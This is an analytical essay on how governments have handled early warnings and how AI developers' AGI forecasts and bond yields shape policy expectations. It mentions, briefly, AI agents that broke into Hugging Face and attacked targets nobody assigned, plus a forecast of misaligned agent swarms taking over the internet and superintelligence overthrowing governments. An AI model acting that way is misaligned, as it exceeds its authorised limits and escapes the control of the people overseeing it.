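Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, warned in *Nature* in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could thin the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators. The chemists had laboratory results and a calculation, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and the manufacturers disputed the theory.

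Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays containing CFCs, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978, but progress then stalled. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. A government that waited for better evidence during those years would have become less worried.

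In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40% in a decade. The ozone hole was a nearly ideal warning shot because it was dramatic and lay over an almost uninhabited continent. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole.

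Commercial interests helped too. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and American producers preferred a worldwide rule to one that bound only them.

The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. It let governments tighten the schedule as evidence improved, which is the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. In 1990 they agreed to end production, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that without controls about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

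The Montreal Protocol came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which is expected to last until about 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment. Governments took thirteen years to act, but they were still in time to prevent far worse damage because it built up over decades.

### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer wrote about the problem in 1971. It reached a wider audience in September 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in *Computerworld*.

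Anyone who doubted the warnings about the Year 2000 computer bug could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened, and the deadline was certain. Even so, President Clinton did not order federal agencies to make their critical systems ready until February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. Banks and other large companies had started earlier, partly because regulators and customers demanded it. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost of repairs across the country at about $100 billion.

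Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug had been wasted. Their best evidence is that countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had spent much less, also escaped serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that organisations could have left many minor systems alone and repaired whatever broke.

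The comparison between countries is weaker evidence against the year 2000 repairs than it looks, because countries that started late relied less on old software and could buy programs that American companies had already repaired. Some unrepaired systems also caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. It seems likely that the repairs to important systems were necessary and that much of the checking elsewhere was not. The response came in time, but by preventing failures it also removed much of the evidence that it was needed.

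### Whether voters reward prevention

The year-2000 problem raises the question of whether politicians gain anything by preventing a disaster. To study this, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 US counties with federal disaster spending in those counties over the previous three years. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They tracked changes within each county, so that one that always votes Republican or often floods would not distort the result, and they also removed the effect of national swings.

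When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending brought no measurable gain, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a gain close to the one from relief.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, a bargain that voters were ignoring. Statistical error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, and the next project might be less useful than past ones. But the government was spending only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

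Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not relief spending for public purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study does not establish whether voters failed to reward it because they undervalue prevention or because they prefer money in their own hands. An AI safety law would do badly with voters under either explanation.

Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief spending, which limits what the study can prove. The researchers allowed for earlier votes and several other differences, but something they did not measure, such as local campaigning, could still have affected both the spending and the result.

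A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% called flood protection their top concern. Part of that drop reflects the different wording of the questions. Decades earlier, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government had begun improving the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

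Voters may be open to persuasion about spending on disaster preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on survey research that traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness and found that experience of disasters mattered less. Visible prevention may also win votes. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants for local projects, and the Democratic vote in 2000 held up 1.9 points better there than elsewhere. However, the agency chose the communities, so the grants may not explain the difference.

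### COVID-19

China reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of January, epidemiologists knew that the virus passed between people, and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. Italy found a large outbreak in late February and locked down the whole country on 9 March. Britain, which had seen Italy's outbreak and lockdown, did the same on 23 March, 53 days after the emergency declaration.

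Delay was harmful because Covid-19 infections were growing exponentially. Infections that double every three and a half days quadruple in a week. Britain's official inquiry reported in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure comes from modelling, and ministers at the time had poor data on how far the virus had spread. But most European governments acted late in the first wave, even though they took the warning seriously enough to discuss it for weeks.

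In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied what eventually led governments to act. They followed 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They recorded when each country introduced nationwide measures such as closing schools and cancelling public events, then estimated how much various conditions changed the chance of a country adopting a measure on a given day.

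Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, even though they were at different stages of the epidemic. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted. Its daily chance of adopting a measure rose by about 32% for each additional country in its region that had adopted it.

Stronger democracies adopted measures more slowly, mainly school and workplace closures. On a 100-point index of electoral democracy, each extra point reduced the daily chance of adoption by about 6%. A nine-point difference, which is typical between these countries, reduced it by about 43%. But this estimate is barely statistically significant, and the range of uncertainty runs from almost no reduction to about two-thirds. Stronger democracies also responded more to what their neighbours did. By the study's main estimates, two more adoptions in the region would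 have roughly cancelled the effect of a nine-point difference.

The figures are weaker evidence that governments copied each other than they appear. Neighbouring countries faced the same virus at nearly the same time and saw the same news from Italian hospitals, so they might have responded similarly without imitating each other. Sebhatu and colleagues allowed for deaths, hospital capacity and population density, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also could not say which countries acted at the right time, because a slower government might have been careless or might have been avoiding an unnecessary closure.

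### Democracies and autocracies

The OECD contains hardly any dictatorships, so none of this shows that they handle danger better. Several early studies found that autocracies had fewer COVID-19 deaths, but those studies relied on what governments reported. In *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) checked those reports against excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Their main sample covered 93 countries from March 2020 to December 2021, and they adjusted for wealth, age, infections, vaccination and the strictness of government measures.

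Democracies reported more COVID-19 deaths than less democratic countries but did not have more excess deaths. In the main sample they had somewhat fewer, but that result was weak and disappeared in a larger sample that added 65 countries with less reliable data. The difference in reporting was clearer. Each month, the most autocratic countries left about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people out of their official figures than the most democratic ones did, which would be more than 6,000 deaths in a country of 50 million.

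The study cannot prove that any particular government lied. A country may also miss deaths because it has few tests or weak health services, and the researchers could adjust for these only imperfectly. But their results remove the main evidence for an autocratic advantage.

In *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024) found that across 80 countries in 2020, each extra point on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. However, the index includes a score for how well the government functions, so the study partly shows that well-run countries coped better. Only ten of the countries were authoritarian, and many dictatorships had no usable figures.

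*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an analysis by *The Economist* of epidemics from 1960 to February 2020, which found that death rates were lower on average in democracies. The economist Amartya Sen observed in 1999 that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He thought a free press and the prospect of an election made it dangerous for a government to ignore starving people.

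Sen's explanation concerns harm that people can see, so it gives less reason to expect democracies to act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The mortality studies have a similar limit. They count deaths over many months, so their results also reflect everything a government did after its first mistakes. A democracy can respond slowly in March and still have fewer deaths by December, which fits Runciman's view that democracies recover well after a bad start.

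### What the famous cases leave out

People remember warnings that came true or drew a notable response. If the table had included climate change, democracies would look much worse. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, but governments did not adopt the first climate treaty until 1992.

In 1976 the US government acted quickly on a warning of a flu pandemic that never came. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu that February, and some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Seven weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a national vaccination programme. More than 40 million Americans had been vaccinated by December, when the government stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

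The swine flu case shows that a democracy can act quickly on a warning before any disaster, and it also shows one reason officials hesitate. A fair test of how governments treat warnings would start from a full list of the serious warnings they received, including those that came to nothing, but no such list exists for these fields. The four cases can show how delays arise and what ended them, but not how often a warning deserves a response.

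### Which case is closest to AI

Campaigners often compare AI with COVID-19. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (The Spectator, 2026), the campaign group ControlAI recalls that in February 2020 governments watched the number of cases while epidemiologists watched how fast it was doubling. The group argues that ministers are making the same mistake with AI, because the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete unaided doubles every few months.

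The comparison with Covid-19 is a good guide to speed. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it would double nine times in a period as long as the three years between Einstein's letter and the Army's takeover of the atomic bomb project. But epidemiologists knew from earlier epidemics roughly how many infections would lead to a death, and ministers could see hospitals fill up in Lombardy before their own did. Nobody knows how much harm follows when an AI system can complete a task twice as long.

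The year-2000 problem is a closer parallel to the suspicion that AI companies attract, because consultants who warned about it also sold the repairs, much as AI developers profit from systems they describe as dangerous. The consultants' financial interest did not make the warning false, and officials could judge it without trusting them by testing their own computers. With AI, however, the developers hold most of the information about what their newest systems can do, and governments depend heavily on access that the companies grant them.

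The atomic bomb is the closest precedent overall. In 1939, as with AI, the people giving the warning were among the few who understood the technology, and many of them wanted to build it. The technology had not yet harmed anyone, and they feared that a rival country would build it first. Roosevelt responded to that fear by joining the race, and a president whose main worry is failing to "win AI" could also treat today's warnings as a reason to race.

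The atomic bomb differs from AI in two important ways. The argument that persuaded the US government in 1941 relied on a calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need, which other physicists could check. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to show when a system would become uncontrollable. The US government also controlled the bomb programme from the beginning and could decide how fast it went, whereas private companies are building AI with investors' money and will continue unless a government stops them.

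Szilard succeeded when he asked the government to build something but failed when he asked for restraint. Many people who warn about AI are asking for restraint, and only in the ozone case, out of the four, did governments permanently restrict a profitable product. That took thirteen years, even though a few companies made most of the CFCs and the largest of them expected to sell the replacements. An AI developer that had to stop at a certain level of capability could keep selling its existing models, but it would have no harmless substitute for the more powerful ones its investors are paying for.

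## How developers' forecasts shape what officials and the public expect

Many of the dates officials hear for AGI come from the companies trying to build it. Officials cannot test those dates the way they could test the Y2K warnings, so they have to judge each forecast by the forecaster's reasoning, track record and motives.

### What the developers have predicted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has published some of the most detailed forecasts. He writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, and means something close to superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and might lack the maturity to use it. To convey the scale, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

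The table lists forecasts and targets from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Musk and Hassabis gave theirs to the press, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites them in its account of AGI. Amodei's and Altman's come from their essays, testimony and public remarks.

| Speaker and date | Forecast or target | Position in December 2026 |
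|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Senate testimony, July 2023 | In two to three years, AI could enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | The period has passed. In June 2026 Amodei still described biological risks as something that might soon follow |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away | Not yet due. Three thousand days would end in December 2032 |
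| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later | The earliest year is ending without it |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Partly right. Companies began using agents, mainly for programming |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and nearly all of it in a year | Missed for the software industry as a whole. By June 2026, Amodei said, AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies |
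| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI will match people at any task in five to ten years | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further | The earliest date is January 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | In 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through hijacked computers | Not yet due |

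Musk told the *New York Times* in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. That forecast was plainly wrong. In January 2026 Amodei cited a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best systems of late 2025. METR measured a time horizon of about four hours at a 50% success rate, meaning that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people about four hours.

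Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI are harder to score because he gives the earliest date he considers possible and adds that the real one may be much later. But he has pushed that earliest date back. In October 2024, it was the start of 2026, about fifteen months away. Twenty months later, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if established trends held for another year or two, so the earliest date was still about a year away. He had also become more confident, now calling powerful AI likely rather than possible.

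OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and when Altman announced it, he said the company might completely fail to meet it. Officials who quote the date as a forecast are claiming more than he did.

### How a forecast reaches government

Developers can put their forecasts in writing when a government asks for advice. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan, that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The White House received more than 10,000 responses, and the plan it published that July did not adopt Anthropic's date.

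Testimony gets more attention because legislators have to listen to it. On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned from the company. Toner said outsiders did not realise how seriously the leading companies took the goal of building AGI. Saunders thought AGI might be as little as three years away, according to Time. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said human-level AI was no longer ten or twenty years off and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". He may also have had other forecasts in mind, but he left out Saunders's qualification that three years was the low end.

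Private briefings are harder to trace than public forecasts. In January 2025, amid rumours of a breakthrough, Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman would brief US officials privately. Altman then told the public that OpenAI had not built AGI and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

People also carry their expectations between industry and government when they change jobs. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. He recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view, given as a private citizen, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Sceptics make similar moves. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen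 Horowitz until November 2024 and then a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' business ties.

Few officials will read the 19,000-word essay containing Amodei's January 2026 forecast, so many will know the forecast only from the press. Semafor opened its short item on the essay by saying that world-transforming AI could be two years away. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) led with Amodei's claim that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century.

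A forecast by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, can be traced to statements by technology executives. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to public statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Dozens of scientists signed an open letter that November asking her to withdraw the claim.

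Amodei had given the year as the earliest date, but von der Leyen presented it as the expected one. Her staff could have seen the difference from his full sentence.

The effect on the public is harder to isolate. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that most Americans expected AGI within five years, Time reported. ChatGPT had been available for eight months by then, so people may have been judging from their own use of it.

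### Why officials discount the forecasts

According to Time, policymakers in Washington had mostly treated AGI as marketing hype or a loose metaphor before the 2024 hearing. They had some reason to, because a developer that predicts AI will soon transform the economy is also predicting that its own business will be worth a great deal. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted in September 2026 that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share offering and xAI had raised $20 billion while their leaders called for a slower pace. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement.

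Companies may also gain from the rules they ask for. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) points out that the firms that would profit from AGI also call for safety regulation, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete. He adds that defence contractors and the officials who buy from them profit from talk of a race with China.

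Other officials object that the companies are leaving them with a problem to solve. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Axios that AI companies must take responsibility for their risks. That complaint fits some warnings better than others, since Amodei had published a three-step plan three weeks earlier.

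Amodei blames timing more than motives. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that people who looked only at what AI could do in 2023 and 2024 saw something like a new consumer app. He could not show them the later systems, and he concedes that nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Economists distinguish cheap talk, which anyone can produce, from costly signals, which people are unlikely to send unless they mean them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from alarm might issue a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 60% of cases where it is not. Its warning should raise the official's estimate only from 10% to about 14%. Suppose instead that the company asks for limits that would hurt its own business, and that it would do this in 50% of cases where the danger is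 real and 10% of cases where it is not. That request should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%.

Anthropic's recent proposals look like costly signals at first. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that outside experts test all models above a certain level of computing power, and that government be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not its rivals did the same. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The computing threshold would exempt small firms, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, but it would still apply to a new rival that tried to train a very large model.

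A developer that proposes a law gives up little until it passes, and a limit on every company at once would keep the leading ones ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If so, his request for coordination is a weaker signal than it seems, and Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators on its own is a better one. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need the company's internal figures to check this.

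A company's response to a specific bill is a better test of its support for regulation than what its chief executive writes. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that government should license the most powerful models, yet OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reported that a year later OpenAI suggested California treat it as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice and other agreements. Anthropic supported the disclosure law that California passed in 2025. The two companies issue similar warnings, but on this evidence Anthropic has been more willing to accept laws that respond to them.

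The developers' fears seem to predate their commercial interest in them. According to Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mallaby, who wrote a book on DeepMind, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met at a lecture on AI safety before they started the company in 2010. Musk was already saying in 2012 that AI terrified him. Altman and Musk discussed safety when they planned OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.

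That history is good evidence that the founders are sincere, but they could still be wrong about dates. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start or join a company trying to build it, so many people at these companies would expect it soon even if most experts elsewhere expected a long wait. Senator Josh Hawley gave more weight to the witnesses who testified in September 2024 because they had left the industry and had less reason to promote it. Leaving removes some of the financial motive, but it does little to correct for who joined in the first place.

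People who dismiss warnings also have financial interests. A venture capitalist with money in AI start-ups gains from light regulation, and a chipmaker gains if governments see no danger in selling its products abroad. An official who discounts Amodei's warnings because Amodei owns shares in Anthropic should discount these dismissals similarly.

### GPT-5 and the belief that progress had stalled

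OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the improvement was modest. The software that chose which version of the model would answer was faulty, and users disliked the new model's colder manner so much that OpenAI brought back an older one. Sam Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

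Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said the pessimists had predicted that one model would improve itself until it left all others behind. He wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that people still had to give the models their goals and check their work. He said predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI itself, though he allowed that the situation could change. Krishnan went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong".

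Sacks's evidence did not support such a broad conclusion. Similar scores show that the companies are close together, but they don't measure how fast the companies are advancing. The prediction of a runaway lead also concerned what would happen once AI did most AI research itself, and hardly anyone claimed that this had begun by August 2025. Transformer pointed out at the time that GPT-5 was not a much bigger model than its predecessors and that its METR time horizon fell on the existing exponential trend. It also reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed repair before anyone could use it, which was a reason for caution about that trend.

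AI progress showed little sign of stalling over the next year. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. The company thought that in 2027 systems might handle tasks that take a person weeks. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. As the head of an AI developer, he has a stake in that claim.

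The sceptics were partly right. The acceleration Amodei described was happening across the industry, so Sacks was right that no single company had taken a decisive lead. Krishnan was also right, by any strict definition of AGI, if he meant only that it would not arrive within a year. But one disappointing product could not rule out AGI within three or five years, the period that matters for legislation.

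It is unclear how much the episode changed policy. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (September 2025) reported that Krishnan saw the race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications. On that view, selling technology abroad helps win the race, whereas someone who expected AGI soon would worry more about arming a rival. But the administration had already decided in July to let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China, so GPT-5 probably gave officials another argument for a policy they already favoured.

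Dean Ball, an adviser who left that White House in August 2025, did not stay sceptical of slowing down. He later signed a public letter in favour of pacing AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a post in which Ball says he wants a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

### What a missed forecast should cost

Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving within two years, a sceptic gives it 2%, and an official considers the two forecasts equally credible. If it has not arrived after two years, the official should still put about 43% on the forecaster being the better guide, because the forecaster had also said it probably would not arrive. If the forecaster had given a 90% chance, that figure would fall to about 9%.

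A wrong forecast therefore does far more damage if it was stated confidently than if it was hedged, and people often drop the hedges when they repeat a forecast. Developers share the blame when they give a range of dates without probabilities, because nobody can then say what would count as a miss. Amodei, by contrast, stated his forecast about code flatly and with a short deadline, so officials were entitled to trust his next dates less. But the forecast was mainly wrong about how quickly other companies would adopt the tools, so the miss is weaker evidence about how quickly the tools would improve.

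Officials can also do damage by acting on a forecast that proves too early. According to a Lawfare critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027, security officials can justify almost anything to reach superintelligence first if it seems three years away. They might nationalise AI companies or exclude foreign researchers, which would stifle the collaboration that could make AI safer.

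### The case against talking about AGI

The AI Now Institute objects to people invoking AGI to settle arguments about other issues. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has played down data centres' harm to the climate, arguing that people will not organise to solve climate change and AI might. The institute says that past promoters of technology at least had to explain how it would solve a problem, whereas promoters of AGI can say that AGI will work out the solution.

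The institute adds that what counts as AGI keeps changing. OpenAI's mission statement defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on an ambitious AI programme, partly from fear of Japan, and the programme failed to meet its own goals.

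It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a useful corrective to the companies' confidence, but the question was about only one method, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect somebody to find a better one within a few years.

Lindsay, who studies military technology, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at close to zero. Following the philosopher John Haugeland, he argues that computers "don't give a damn". In his view, they have no stake in the world and cannot make commitments, so people will still have to supply the judgement in war. He worries more about leaders starting a war because they overestimate their AI, officers losing the ability to think for themselves, and investors losing faith in AI and setting off a financial crisis.

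Lindsay may be right about judgement, but that would not make him right about danger. He defines AGI as one system that exceeds people in every area, and most of the warnings do not depend on a system that capable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and they did not have to care about anything in Haugeland's sense to do so.

Both critics also say that attention to AGI draws attention away from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people worry more about that threat, but not less about bias or misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured opinion just after reading. The critics could still be right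 about Congress, because legislators have limited time to spend on each issue.

### What dismissal has cost

In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the developers' warnings may be self-serving but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Amodei thinks dismissal has already done harm. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic and other advocates of safety had mostly asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because little else seemed possible. Governments were beginning to act, but he feared their action was at least a year behind the technology.

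His own account suggests the loss was smaller than a list of missing laws would imply. He concedes that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most serious risks and imposed pointless duties. The stronger complaint concerns preparation that would have been useful even if the forecasts were wrong. Saunders told the Senate in 2024 that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI employees could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Requiring companies to fix that would have been sensible whether AGI was three or thirty years away.

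## What investors believe about AGI and how their stakes affect politics

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices give officials an independent check on AI developers' forecasts. Markets also affect politics directly, because restraining AI may reduce the value of voters' savings.

### The interest-rate test

The best-known attempt to infer AI timelines from markets uses interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that someone who expects to be either far richer or dead in ten years has little reason to save today. If many people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. The prospect of transformative AI should therefore raise rates whether investors expect it to go well or badly.

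The rate that matters is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Economists approximate it as

r ≈ ρ + δ + θg

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (the return people want simply for waiting), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how much people dislike consuming far more in some years than in others. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expect 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is 7%. Chow and colleagues assume that transformative AI under human control would make the world economy grow by at least 30% a year, which would put the rate at 31%.

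Chow and colleagues have reasonable evidence that growth and interest rates are linked. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries also support this link. The evidence on extinction risk is weaker, since there is no past extinction to compare with bond prices. In an earlier essay, they relied on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less in their future when they expect shorter lives, but they are only indirect evidence of how extinction risk would affect the price of government debt.

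At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, their mistake was worth at least $1 trillion in the market for US government bonds alone.

### What real rates imply in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield (the annual return to a buyer who holds them to maturity) directly measures the real rate. On 23 November 2026 this yield was 3.19% for 30-year bonds and 2.78% for ten-year bonds, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German finance site aktiencheck. Four days earlier the Treasury had sold these ten-year bonds at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002.

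A real rate of 3.19% is about what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2%. But the formula would have given roughly the same rate in 2022, when the 30-year rate averaged only 0.7%, so something else, such as strong demand for safe assets, must have been holding rates down. The change in rates since 2022 is therefore more informative than their level.

The examples above also assume that everyone is certain of what is coming. An investor who thinks transformation is only possible still wants savings in case it does not happen. Suppose a bond payment would be worthless to its owner after a transformation, because the owner would be either dead or too rich to need the money. A 25% chance of transformation before the bond matures would then cut the bond's value by a quarter and raise its yield.

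| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Increase in ten-year real yield | Increase in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.1 points | about 0.4 points |
| 25% | about 2.9 points | about 1 point |
| 50% | about 7 points | about 2.3 points |

The ten-year yield is the better guide to short timelines because the compensation has to fit into fewer years. If investors thought transformation by 2036 was as likely as not, that yield should be near 10%. It has risen by about 1.2 points since the end of 2022, which would imply only an 11% chance by 2036 even if AI caused the whole rise. The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.6 points, which on the same assumption would imply a chance of about 38% by 2056. Investors as a group do not seem to expect AGI to transform the economy within a decade, but bond prices are compatible with a substantial chance of it within three decades.

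AI probably caused only part of the rise. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of the 2026 increase in real yields to an inflation shock. Financial Express' *Why US Treasury yields are hitting levels not seen in decades*, from October, lists as causes higher oil prices from the war with Iran, an increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and a federal debt above $40 trillion. It also cites the bank ING's estimate that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly by raising hopes of growth. If a fifth of the rise since 2022 came from AI, the implied chances would fall to about 2% by 2036 and 9% by 2056.

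Others give AI a larger role in raising yields because AI companies are borrowing heavily. This effect has little to do with AGI, since a boom in railway building would raise interest rates in the same way. Christian Stracke of the investment firm PIMCO names AI companies' demand for capital as the main cause of higher yields. Large technology companies had issued nearly $280 billion of debt by mid-October, competing with governments for the same lenders. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) likewise links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by both AI companies and governments.

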